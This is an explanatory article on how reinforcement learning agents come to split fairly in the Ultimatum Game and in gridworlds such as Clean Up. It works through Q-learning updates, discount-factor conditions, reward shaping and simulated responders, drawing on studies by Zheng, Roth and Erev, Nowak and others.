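# How reinforcement learning agents learn fairness and other social norms in bargaining games and gridworlds

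## What are these games and gridworlds, and what counts as fairness in them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers who study social behaviour place two or more agents in a small game, let them play it many times, and record whether they come to share, help, punish or follow rules. Economists and biologists had studied similar questions with older models in which simulated players mostly copy whichever neighbour earns more. A reinforcement learner needs no information about its neighbours' earnings, because it learns from the results of its own choices. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, consider this closer to human life, where people usually see what others do but often do not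 know what others earn.

A bargaining game can end after one exchange between two players, and you can work out on paper what a selfish player would do. A gridworld is a simulated world of square cells where several agents move around and gather food for hundreds of steps. Fairness there is mostly about how the agents divide the work and the food.

### The Ultimatum Game

The standard bargaining game is the Ultimatum Game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) brought into the laboratory in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. One player, the proposer, offers part of a sum of 10 to a second player, the responder, who can accept or reject the offer but cannot make a counter-offer. If the responder accepts an offer of 3, the responder gets 3 and the proposer keeps 7. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

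Assume that both players care only about their own money and that offers come in whole units. The responder, who moves last, will accept any offer of 1 or more, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. The proposer can foresee this and has no reason to offer more than 1, so they offer 1 and keep 9 (or offer 0 and keep everything, if the responder would accept 0, which is no worse for them than rejecting). Game theorists call such an outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is the best available from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

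The result changes if the responder can commit in advance to an acceptance threshold, the smallest offer they will accept. Suppose the threshold and the offer are both 5. A proposer who raises the offer to 6 keeps 4 instead of 5, and one who lowers it to 4 is rejected and gets nothing. The responder can't gain either, because a lower threshold still yields 5 and a higher one yields nothing. Since neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, this is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of any other matching threshold and offer, such as 2 and 2 or 8 and 8. Güth and Kocher note in their survey *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013) that every possible division of the sum is an equilibrium outcome.

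Backward induction rules out all of these equilibria except those with the lowest offers, because it assumes that the responder won't carry out a threat to refuse. Someone who has vowed to refuse anything under 5 would still rather take an offer of 1 than get nothing. A responder who is committed to refusing low offers makes the threat credible and can gain from it. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, point out that a responder who accepts less than others do may be offered less as a result, if proposers can find out the lowest offer that responder will accept.

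Learning agents can settle into many different stable outcomes. If the proposer offers 5 and the responder's threshold is 5, neither has a reason to change, and the same is true if both numbers are 2, so the starting estimates and chance events in early play can matter a good deal. The two players also lose different amounts when a deal fails. In an example from Akdeniz and van Veelen, a responder who refuses 1 out of 10 loses 1, while the proposer loses 8 if an offer of 2 would have been accepted. Proposers therefore have more to gain from avoiding rejection than responders have from accepting low offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that this asymmetry explains human behaviour, because models based on it alone predict that a threshold of zero should be the most common and that higher thresholds should be steadily rarer, and laboratory data do not fit that pattern.

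People stay well away from the selfish solution. In the 1982 experiment, as summarised in Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, players new to the game offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offers were for exactly half. A week later the average was 32%, only 2 offers were for half, and responders turned down 5 of the 21. Later studies found somewhat higher offers. Güth and Kocher give 40% to 50% as the usual range and note that responders almost always accept such offers. In the pooled results in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026), by Schank and Miller, the mean offer was 41.5%, an even split was the most common choice, and fewer than 4% of offers were for a tenth of the sum or less.

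Responders often reject low offers, although accounts differ on how often. Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025), in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, report that responders in Western, industrialised societies reject offers below 20% about half the time. Güth and Kocher describe acceptance as falling quickly towards zero in that range. The average acceptance threshold in Schank and Miller's data is 27.1%, well below the average offer. This gap departs from equilibrium, since a proposer who knew the threshold could lower the offer to match it. But proposers do not usually know the threshold, and it varies from person to person, so it is less surprising that they leave a margin.

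In the closely related Dictator Game, the responder cannot refuse, so the first player decides how much the second one gets.

### One step of learning

Many of the bargaining studies use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one row for each situation it can be in (its state) and one column for each thing it can do (its actions). Each entry, written Q(s, a), is a running estimate of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. Most of the time the agent picks the action with the highest entry in the current row. Occasionally it picks at random, because otherwise it would never discover that an action it had written off has become a good one. After each round it revises the entry it has just used:

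$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's next situation, and the last term is the best estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate η sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now.

For example, a proposer might play the same responder repeatedly, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Its current estimate for offering 3 is 50, the long-run value of earning 5 in every round forever (5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50). The best estimate in the next situation is also 50. If the responder accepts the offer of 3, the reward is 7 and the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (7 + 0.9 × 50) = 50.2. If the responder rejects it, the reward is 0 and the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 50) = 49.5.

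One rejection undoes two and a half acceptances, so the estimate for offering 3 will rise above 50 only if the responder accepts more than five times in seven. Above that same rate, a risky payoff of 7 is worth more on average than a certain payoff of 5. The agent never computes that fraction and has no notion of a fair share. It makes small corrections to a table of estimates, and the responder's behaviour determines what those estimates become.

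The same equation applies to a responder. Refusing an offer of 2 means losing 2 immediately. With γ = 0, only that loss counts, so refusing always looks worse. With γ = 0.9, refusing can be better if the situation that follows is worth at least 2.3 more than the one that follows acceptance, perhaps because the proposer offers more after a refusal. This works only if the agent's state includes something about the previous round. Otherwise, the next row of the table is the same whether the responder accepts or refuses, and refusing can never make up for the immediate loss. Zheng and colleagues accordingly treat the choice of state as central to these models. In one study they review, the state is the pair of strategies from the previous round.

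### What an agent sees and does in a gridworld

Many studies use a game called Clean Up, whose map has an orchard and a river. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow in the orchard only while agents keep the water reasonably clean. In the version that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes, an agent gets 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it fires a beam that clears waste. Every agent therefore benefits from a clean river but scores higher if another agent cleans it. Agents can also step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a different beam that tags a rival. A game lasts 1,000 steps.

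The agent's view is usually limited. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such environments, gives each agent a window of 11 by 11 cells, with a number for the kind of object in each cell. For Clean Up, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses seven layers of zeros and ones to mark the positions of the agent itself, other agents, apples, waste, river, walls and beams. None of these layers records how many apples another agent has eaten, so the agent cannot directly tell whether it is richer or poorer than its neighbours. A researcher who wants it to respond to inequality has to supply that information some other way.

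A table of estimates would be far too large here. Even if each of the 121 cells could hold only one of five things, there would be around 10⁸⁴ possible views. Researchers instead use a neural network that takes in the view and outputs either estimates for the actions or the probabilities of taking them. The agent still learns from reward by the same principle.

Clean Up is a social dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all do. Guo and colleagues use a more exact test, which compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Players must get more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than they would by cooperating while all the others defect. Defectors must also get more than cooperators either when few others cooperate, where the motive to defect is fear of exploitation, or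 when many do, where the motive is greed. Cooperation in this test is a way of behaving learned over many steps, whereas a proposer in the Ultimatum Game only chooses a number.

Whether the amount to be shared is fixed also affects what fairness can mean. In the Ultimatum Game the sum is fixed, and players can waste it only by rejecting an offer. In Clean Up the number of apples depends on how much the agents clean. A gridworld can go badly because agents share unequally or because there is little to share, and the total score alone does not show which happened. Guo and colleagues therefore also count the water tiles that agents clean.

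### Payoff and reward

Payoff here means the money or points a player receives from the game, and reward means the number the learner is trained to maximise. The two are often identical, which makes the agent selfish by construction. But the researcher chooses the reward and can include terms that are not part of the payoff.

One option is to give every agent the group's total as its reward. If two players are splitting 10, any accepted offer is then worth 10 to both, whether the split is 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. Agents trained this way have an incentive to reach a deal, or to clean a river, but their reward doesn't depend on how the gains are divided.

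Another option is an intrinsic reward, a term that depends on how the agents' payoffs compare. Guo and colleagues include one such method, Social Value Orientation. It converts the ratio of others' average payoff to the agent's own into an angle, which is 45° when the two are equal, and subtracts a penalty that grows as the angle moves away from a target. For example, a proposer might have a target of 45° and an illustrative penalty of 0.2 per degree. If it keeps 9 and gives 1, the angle is about 6°, so its payoff is 9 but its reward is about 1.3. An even split has no penalty, so the payoff and reward are both 5. Inequity aversion, a dislike of having less or more than others, enters the reward in much the same way.

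An even split from this proposer looks the same as one from a selfish proposer whose partner refuses anything less. The payoffs are the same, but different rewards produced the behaviour.

### Four meanings of "fair"

Papers in this field use the word for at least four different things, often without saying which.

The simplest definition of fairness is an equal outcome. Güth and Kocher define a fair offer as half the sum, and the gridworld equivalent is agents collecting similar numbers of apples. Equality is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect how much the players get in total. The outcome is also equal when one player rejects an offer and both get nothing, or when no agent in an orchard cleans or eats.

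In other work, an offer is fair if the responder will accept it. Fairness then depends on the partner: an offer of 1 out of 10 is fair to a responder with a threshold of 1, while an offer of 4 is unfair to one who insists on 5. Selfish proposers can easily meet this standard. Suppose that the rejection rate falls linearly from 100% for an offer of nothing to zero for an even split, which is roughly the pattern in Schank and Miller's data. A proposer then earns 1.8 on average by offering 1, 3.2 by offering 2, 4.8 by offering 4, and 5 by offering 5, so a proposer who cares only about its own earnings would split evenly. Fair behaviour that an agent shows only because unfair behaviour would earn it less is strategic fairness, and counting even splits doesn't distinguish it from fairness with other motives.

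A responder can refuse unfair treatment by giving up money. Someone who turns down 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to deny the proposer 8. Güth and Kocher regard these refusals as a greater challenge to the selfish model than generous offers, because a selfish proposer may make a generous offer to avoid rejection, while a responder who refuses in a single game loses money and gains nothing. This argument is weaker in repeated games, where refusing one offer may lead to a better one later. A learning agent might therefore reject low offers because its reward penalises inequality or because rejecting them gets it better offers later.

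The last meaning of fairness is conformity to a social norm, a shared pattern of behaviour that a group upholds through approval or punishment. The norm need not be equality. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players bid at auction for the roles of proposer and responder. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, equal splits almost disappeared, and responders got about a third of the total. Those players may well have thought a third was fair, given what each side had paid.

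A norm also requires an expected sanction, not just a regularity in behaviour. In Commons Harvest, another gridworld in *SocialJax*, apples grow back only where others remain nearby, so a group that always picks the last apple in a patch destroys its own food supply. If each agent spares the last apple because it has learned that doing so increases its reward, the group has a useful habit. The habit becomes a norm if an agent that takes the last apple can expect a sanction, such as a hit from another agent's beam.

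## Do agents that only maximise their own payoff learn to split fairly?

Two Q-learning agents tend to learn to split the sum evenly in the Ultimatum Game if they play each other for long enough and give enough weight to future rewards, even though each is rewarded only with its own payoff. In earlier models of learning and evolution, players mostly settled on offers below half or drifted down to the smallest possible offer, and researchers had to add something, such as noise or information about a responder's past, to keep offers up.

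### Models before Q-learning

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, studied players that keep a score for each option. A player picks an option with probability proportional to its score, then adds the payoff it receives to that score. Suppose a proposer is choosing between offering 2 and offering 4 out of 10, and both options have a score of 5. If it offers 4 and the responder accepts, the proposer earns 6, the score for offering 4 rises to 11, and the chance that it offers 4 in the next round is about 69%. This is a form of reinforcement learning, but it has no discount factor and no memory of the previous round, so a responder can't learn to hold out for a better offer.

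Even so, low offers took a long time to prevail. Roth and Erev gave 100 pairs random starting scores, limited offers to whole numbers from 1 to 9, and let each pair play 100,000 rounds. In one version, options that fell below a 1% probability disappeared for good. At the end, the most common offer was 3, 4 or 5 in 60 of the 100 pairs, and it was 1 in only five pairs. This is largely because the proposer loses more than the responder when a low offer is refused. Since scores grow by the amount earned, proposers learn to avoid refusals before responders learn to accept low offers.

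How long the higher offers lasted depended on the version of the model. Roth and Erev also tried a version in which old scores fade by 0.1% a round and a little of each payoff goes to the neighbouring options. After 100,000 rounds, 80 of 100 pairs had 2 as their most common offer, and in the five pairs followed for a million rounds it ended at 1. They considered the early rounds more relevant to people, and the model did well in those rounds. When they took the starting scores from the first choices of people in four countries, simulated Israeli proposers moved from keeping half to keeping 6 out of 10 within about four rounds, and simulated Slovenian proposers stayed at half. The real players had done the same. The learning rule has no bias towards sharing. In two other games it led quickly to the selfish equilibrium, and so did human play.

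Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, modelled whole populations instead of pairs. Proposers choose an offer out of 40, responders choose the lowest offer they will accept, and strategies that earn more than average become more common, following the replicator dynamics. Starting from an even mix of all strategies, proposers ended up offering 9, a little over a fifth. Gale and colleagues then added noise by having some players mistake the game for another one and pick a strategy at random. The offer stayed at 9 with ten times as much noise among responders as among proposers, and was 7 with equal noise. It fell to 2 or 3 when proposers were ten times noisier than responders, and to 1 when they were a hundred times noisier.

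A responder who refuses 4 out of 40 loses out only when somebody offers 4. Once few proposers do, refusing such offers loses the responder almost nothing, and random mistakes can keep enough of these responders in the population that low offers earn less on average than higher ones. Gale and colleagues argue that responders do make more mistakes than proposers, because they have less at stake and so less reason to be careful. But the mechanism doesn't favour an even split. The outcome barely changed when as many as 95% of the mistaken players chose exactly half, and Gale and colleagues expect chance shocks to move the population to the lowest offer over a very long time. *Execution errors enable the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) also traces fairness to mistakes, specifically mistakes in carrying out a strategy.

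In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) simulated a population whose members reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, with small random changes to the offer each offspring makes and the lowest offer it would accept. Both fell almost to zero. According to *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023), models in which players copy higher earners often produce the same result.

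A smaller version of the game, with one high and one low offer, makes it easier to see why. Fair players make high offers and refuse low ones, while soft players make high offers but would accept low ones. As long as everyone offers high, the two types earn the same, so the number of soft players can grow by chance. Once there are enough soft players, a player who offers low earns more than everyone else, and low offers take over. Nowak and colleagues prevented this by letting proposers sometimes find out what a responder had accepted before and reduce their offers accordingly. Soft players then earn less than fair ones, and fairness can evolve even if no two players ever meet twice.

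In the two population models, players copy whoever earns more. A responder who refuses a low offer bears the whole loss, and if the proposer learns to offer more, the benefit goes to whoever that proposer meets next. A Q-learning responder that faces the same proposer every round receives the better offers itself. People seem to learn both by copying others and from their own payoffs. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which imitation could account for about 62% of people's strategic choices.

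### Two Q-learning agents

In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two Q-learning agents divide a sum of 1. The proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. The responder picks one of the same numbers as its acceptance threshold, without seeing the offer. The agents swap roles every round, so each keeps one Q-table for proposing and another for responding. The state is the previous round's offer and threshold, which gives each table nine rows. The tables start with random values, and an agent picks at random 1% of the time.

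With a low learning rate (η) and a high discount factor (γ), nearly all offers and thresholds ended up at 0.5. If either condition failed, the agents mostly played the selfish strategy, with an offer and a threshold of 0.3. Offers of 0.8 almost disappeared except when η was high and γ low.

Fair play became much less common as the low offer rose. At η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, play was almost entirely fair when the low offer was 0.1, around 80% fair at 0.25, and about evenly split between fair and selfish at 0.45. Changing the generous offer had little effect. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) added a second objective to this model in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*. For payoff-only agents with fixed roles and a low offer of 0.3, they found that about 85% of play was fair.

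Zheng and colleagues think this resembles human behaviour, because most of their responders would refuse an offer below 20% and are more willing to accept one of 45% to 50%. The resemblance is loose, though. When the low offer is 45%, about half of the responders would refuse it because they accept nothing below 50%, whereas people almost always accept offers of that size. The refusals are also mostly hypothetical, since agents rarely fail to agree once their behaviour has settled. In the 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other models of adaptive learning might reproduce the same patterns.

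#### How a pair gets there

Over roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the agents mainly learn to reach deals. Thresholds of 0.8 disappear first, because they lead to the most refusals. Once those are rare, a proposer gains nothing by offering 0.8, so that offer disappears too. The combination of a 0.3 offer and a 0.5 threshold also disappears, because it always fails. Three combinations of offer and threshold remain: (0.5, 0.5), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3).

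The combination (0.5, 0.3) doesn't last. The responder gets 0.5 whether its threshold is 0.5 or 0.3, so it has no immediate reason to raise the threshold, and each successful round strengthens its estimate for 0.3. Eventually the proposer tries offering 0.3, finds that the responder accepts, and earns 0.7 instead of 0.5. The same weakness let soft players undermine fairness in Nowak and colleagues' population.

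Here, though, the pair can return from (0.3, 0.3) to an even split. The responder sometimes tries a threshold of 0.5 and refuses the next low offer. If the proposer reacts by offering 0.5, both start earning 0.5 a round and the even split becomes stable. If the proposer keeps offering 0.3, the responder earns nothing, goes back to a threshold of 0.3, and the selfish outcome becomes stable. Some pairs also move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.3) early on, when the responder lowers its threshold by chance and the proposer takes advantage. After that, random choices rarely change either outcome. An average of 85% fair play therefore reflects how many pairs end up fair more than how often a given pair splits evenly.

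#### Where it fails

Zheng and colleagues looked closely at three combinations of learning parameters that don't produce reliable fairness:

- With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, only (0.3, 0.3) is stable. With so little weight on later rounds, refusing never pays.
- With η = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the agents give the future plenty of weight but overwrite what they have learned almost at once. Play moves about without a clear direction, and (0.5, 0.3) survives alongside the fair and selfish outcomes. From (0.3, 0.3), the pair moves to (0.5, 0.3) about 47% of the time, so the proposer often gives away money for no reason.
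- With η = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, responders accept anything and proposers choose more or less at random.

The main result holds when the roles are fixed or random instead of alternating. Zheng and colleagues also arranged 50 agents in a line, each playing its two nearest neighbours, and in the long run more than 80% of choices were fair. This adds less than it might seem to, because each agent keeps separate tables for its two neighbours. What it learns from one doesn't carry over to the other, so the line amounts to many two-player games running side by side.

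Zheng and colleagues let each pair play 100 million rounds before measuring the outcome, which would take more than three years at one round per second. The people in the experiments that Roth and Erev modelled played ten rounds. Human players can't be learning fairness from scratch this way in the laboratory, though they may bring habits from a lifetime of other bargaining, as Gale and colleagues suggest. Learning is also much easier for a proposer whose responders already refuse low offers, as people do, than for one whose partner starts from random estimates.

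### When is it worth refusing?

A simplified calculation shows why both the discount factor and the low offer matter. It is an illustration and leaves out most of the learning process. Suppose the roles are fixed, the proposer is currently offering l, and a single refusal is enough to make it offer m in every later round. A responder that keeps accepting l has a total discounted reward of l/(1 − γ). One that refuses gets nothing now and m from the next round on, which is worth γm/(1 − γ). Refusing is better when

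$$\gamma > \frac{l}{m}$$

With a fair offer of 0.5, γ has to be above 0.6 if the low offer is 0.3, and above 0.9 if it is 0.45.

Both numbers match the simulations closely. With a low offer of 0.3 and η = 0.12, Zheng and colleagues found fair and selfish play equally common at γ = 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the two were about equal at a low offer of 0.45. When they raised the low offer to 0.4, where the calculation requires γ above 0.8, fairness also needed a higher γ than it did at 0.3. The assumption that one refusal is enough is also roughly right. At η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, more than 70% of rounds with an offer of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 were followed by an even split in the next round. Still, two matching points are not much evidence, and the calculation doesn't imply that half of all play should be fair at the point where a responder is indifferent.

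The calculation also ignores the proposer, who can be stubborn too. If the proposer keeps offering 0.3 and the responder gives in, the proposer earns 0.7 a round instead of 0.5. Each round without a deal costs it the 0.5 it could have had by conceding. With the same γ for both players, you can work out how many such rounds each could sit through and still come out ahead, provided the other then gave in for good:

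| Low offer | γ above which one refusal pays | Rounds the responder can wait (γ = 0.9) | Rounds the proposer can wait (γ = 0.9) | Fair play in the simulations of Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 15 | 5 | nearly all |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | about 80% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 (breaks even) | 0 | about half |

The responder can wait longer in every row, but its advantage shrinks as the low offer approaches half. That could be why fairness becomes less common.

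The same reasoning explains why responders don't go on to demand 0.8. A responder with γ = 0.9 could go four rounds without a deal and still gain by moving from 0.5 to 0.8, but the proposer could go eight rounds to prevent it and still be better off. In general, the player who can hold out longer prefers the split with the larger product of the two shares. An even split has the largest possible product, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 for an offer of 0.3 and 0.16 for an offer of 0.8. Bargaining theory calls the split that maximises this product the Nash bargaining solution. Q-learning agents don't calculate any of this, but it suggests that an even split may have an advantage between two equally patient players.

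#### The paper's own boundary

Zheng and colleagues derive a different condition, from the proposer's side. Suppose a pair has settled on (0.3, 0.3) and the responder unexpectedly sets a threshold of 0.5, so the proposer gets nothing. If η is high enough, this one failure pulls the proposer's estimate for offering 0.3 below its estimate for offering 0.5. The two estimates are equal when

$$\eta = \frac{0.2}{0.7 - 0.5\gamma}$$

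where 0.7 and 0.5 are the proposer's payoffs from the two deals and 0.2 is the difference between them.

Zheng and colleagues report that this line agrees well with their simulations, but it doesn't work as a boundary for fairness when γ is low. At γ = 0.6 the line is at η = 0.5, whereas they found fair and selfish play evenly balanced at η = 0.12. At γ = 0.1 it is at η = 0.31, which puts the failed case with η = 0.1 on the fair side. The other points they report are on the correct side of the line. At γ = 0.9 it is at η = 0.8, between the successful case (η = 0.1) and the failed one (η = 0.9).

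The formula probably goes wrong because it covers only the proposer. Zheng and colleagues say that their method can't produce a matching condition for the responder, and at low γ it is the responder that has no reason to hold out. The line seems to mark the learning rate above which a proposer overreacts to a single refusal. That fits the map they draw it on, which shows how often (0.5, 0.3) occurs. Requiring η to be below their line and γ to be above l/m gives the correct outcome for all six parameter combinations they describe in detail, including the evenly balanced one, which lies exactly at γ = 0.6. Six points can't establish a rule, but they suggest that fairness in this model needs a proposer that doesn't overreact to a refusal and a responder that is patient enough.

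### Does fairness need outside factors?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising long-run reward is enough to produce fairness, without any exogenous factor such as reputation or population structure. They are right about the reward, which contains no term for fairness. But the agents learn only strategic fairness, and they play selfishly when the discount factor γ is reduced to 0.1 and the payoffs stay the same.

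But the set-up itself produces some of the fairness that earlier researchers attributed to outside factors. The same two agents meet in every round, and Nowak and colleagues had already pointed out that repeating the Ultimatum Game turns it into something like haggling over a price, which makes fair splits more likely. Comparing this model with imitation in one-shot games therefore changes both the learning rule and the number of meetings.

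The randomly started pairs in Roth and Erev's simulations also played each other repeatedly, using a form of reinforcement learning. In the version with fading scores, their offers still sank to 1 out of 10. So repetition and learning from one's own payoffs don't seem to be enough to produce fair splits without a memory of the last round and some weight on future rewards.

The proposer in *Decoding fairness* gets more information than a real one would, because its state includes the responder's last threshold even when the responder accepted the offer. Someone who offers 5 out of 10 and hears "yes" doesn't normally learn whether 3 would have been enough. Roth and Erev left this information out of their model because their human players couldn't see it, while Nowak and colleagues had to add something similar before fairness would evolve. In the Q-learning model, the information can help or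 hinder fairness, since it lets a proposer notice when a responder has become firmer or softer. Zheng and colleagues don't test what happens without it.

It also matters that the responder sets its threshold before it sees the offer. Once the proposer is offering 0.5, a responder that keeps its threshold at 0.5 loses payoff only in the rare rounds when the proposer tries a lower offer. A responder that decided after seeing the offer would need a separate estimate for an offer of 0.3, and the future gain from refusing would have to outweigh a certain 0.3 every time. A patient agent might still learn to refuse, but this result doesn't show that it would.

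The result may also depend on which offers are allowed. The only alternatives to the low offer of 0.3 are 0.5 and 0.8, so a responder that wants more than 0.3 can't ask for 0.4. With more offers to choose from, a pair might stop before reaching an even split. Moving from 0.3 to 0.4 is worthwhile for the responder if γ is above 0.75, but moving from 0.45 to 0.5 requires a γ above 0.9. Agents with γ = 0.9 could therefore easily settle slightly below half, which would be closer to what people do. Zheng and colleagues list the small set of choices and states as a limitation and propose deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, to allow continuous offers.

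A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, described in a review by Zheng and colleagues, drops the fixed menu. Its agents sit on a two-dimensional grid and use Q-learning to raise, lower or keep their current offer and threshold. Two settings control the size of the adjustments. Fairness was higher than in a comparable model based on imitation, and higher still when the two settings were unequal. A low learning rate and a high discount factor again helped. This is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a menu that includes an exact half, although splits could be fairer than under imitation and still be far from even.

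## What does an agent learn from partners who reject unfair offers?

The responders in *Decoding fairness* had to learn to refuse low offers, and some never did, whereas people refuse them from the start. A proposer has an easier task when its partners already refuse low offers, because it only needs to learn how often each offer is accepted. It then learns to make the offer that earns it the most, which is not necessarily half the sum.

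### The most profitable offer

Let p be the share of the sum that the proposer offers, and A(p) the probability that the responder accepts. The proposer keeps 1 − p if the responder accepts, so its average payoff is

$$(1-p)\,A(p)$$

A higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less to keep. At an offer of 30%, one more percentage point costs the proposer a seventieth of what it keeps, so the increase pays only if the chance of acceptance grows by more than a seventieth of its current level. In general, it pays to raise the offer when

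$$\frac{A'(p)}{A(p)} > \frac{1}{1-p}$$

where A′(p) is the rate at which acceptance rises with the offer.

The table works this out for a sum of 100 and two imaginary responders. The acceptance probabilities are made up.

| Offer | Lenient responder accepts | Proposer's average payoff | Strict responder accepts | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 27 | 5% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 60% | 48 | 15% | 12 |
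| 30 | 85% | **59.5** | 35% | 24.5 |
| 40 | 95% | 57 | 60% | 36 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 95% | **47.5** |
| 60 | 100% | 40 | 100% | 40 |

The best offer is 30 to the lenient responder and 50 to the strict one. A selfish proposer that has learned to split evenly with the strict responder will cut its offer to 30 after enough practice with the lenient one. This is a simple example of strategic fairness. The best offer can also be more than half. An offer of 60 leaves the proposer 40, so it beats an even split only if the responder refuses even splits more than one time in five.

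If the proposer meets a different person every round, A(p) is the share of people whose threshold is p or lower. Suppose the lenient column describes such a group, with thresholds in steps of 10. The average threshold is then 23, but the best offer is still 30 because 40% of people would reject an offer of 20. People's offers in the laboratory exceed the average threshold by a similar margin.

### Training against a simulated person

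A reinforcement learner can need thousands of rounds to find the best offer, and paying people to play that many is slow and expensive. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) therefore trained proposers against a psychological model of a responder.

The model compares each offer with an expected amount. It estimates the average value of u(offer) − u(expectation), where u is the subjective value of a sum of money, and accepts if the estimate is positive. It bases this estimate on a limited number of random samples, drawing extreme outcomes more often than they would occur and giving them less weight to correct for this. Since the samples differ from round to round, the simulated responder can accept an offer in one round and refuse the same offer later.

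In the model, mood changes the strength of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. An offer below the expected amount counts as a loss. A bad mood increases the weight on losses and a good mood reduces it, so the responder refuses more often in a bad mood. This fits experiments in which researchers used film clips or memories to change people's moods and found that people accepted more low offers in a good mood and fewer in a bad one.

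The proposer chooses among eleven offers, from nothing to the whole sum in steps of 10%. It has no memory of the previous round and no discount factor. For each offer it keeps a count of acceptances (S) and a count of refusals (F), and it picks its next offer by a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each of the eleven offers, it draws a random number from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. This is a guess at the probability of acceptance, and the guesses vary less as the counts grow.
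2. It multiplies each guess by the value of what it would keep.
3. It makes the offer with the highest product and updates the count for that offer.

The product is a noisy estimate of (1 − p)A(p). Suppose the responder has accepted 8 out of 10 offers of 40% and the only even split it has been offered. The guesses for the 40% offer average 0.75, so if money counts at face value, the product averages 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The guesses for the even split average 0.67, and the product only 0.33. But the guesses for the even split vary widely because they rest on a single trial, and about one in five is above 0.9, which brings the product above 0.45. The proposer will therefore keep returning to the even split until it has a reliable estimate of what that offer earns.

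Nobandegani and colleagues ran ten proposers for 10,000 rounds against a responder in a neutral mood, and the proposers settled on offering half. In runs of 100,000 rounds, they settled on offering 60% when the responder was in a negative mood and 40% when it was in a positive one.

The learning rule was the same throughout, and only the responder's loss aversion changed. The positive-mood result is the most revealing because the proposers learned to keep the extra 10%, even though an even split was still available and the responder was presumably at least as willing to accept it as before. The agents learned to track the risk of rejection, although Nobandegani and colleagues describe them as learning about fairness. Changing the partner is a useful test of an agent's motive because it can distinguish the two.

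The simulated responder also seems to refuse offers more often than most people do. If the proposer values every unit of money equally, offering 50% earns more than offering 40% only if the responder refuses at least a sixth of the 40% offers. For 60% to be the best offer, the responder must refuse more than a fifth of even splits. These figures would be somewhat lower if the proposer placed less value on each additional unit of money. Since people rarely refuse offers of that size, a proposer trained on this model might offer them more than it needed to. Nobandegani and colleagues did not test their proposers on people. Training with a simulator saves a great deal of time, but any error in its acceptance probabilities directly affects the learned offers.

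### When a group has to agree

*Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) studies a proposer who needs a group's consent. One of N players offers a share p to the other N − 1, and each of them accepts or refuses according to their own threshold. If at least M accept, the proposer keeps 1 − p and the responders divide p equally. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

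The voting rule can change the best offer even if every individual responder stays the same. If each accepts independently with probability a(p), the group's acceptance probability is

$$A(p) = 1-(1-a(p))^{N-1} \quad\text{if } M=1, \qquad A(p) = a(p)^{N-1} \quad\text{if } M=N-1$$

With four responders who each behave like the lenient one in the table, an offer of 20 succeeds 97% of the time if one acceptance is enough. It earns the proposer 78 on average, more than any other offer in the table. If all four have to accept, the same offer succeeds only 13% of the time, and the proposer earns the most on average by offering 50.

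Santos and colleagues found the same pattern in a population of 50 agents that learn by Roth and Erev's rule. As groups grew larger, proposers offered less if one acceptance was enough and more if everyone had to accept.

Acceptance thresholds also rose with group size, towards an average of 0.5. This may largely reflect how little the responders had learned, rather than a learned demand for equality. Thresholds picked at random between 0 and 1 would average 0.5, and responders in a large group have less reason to learn lower ones, because each gets a small share of any offer and loses little by refusing.

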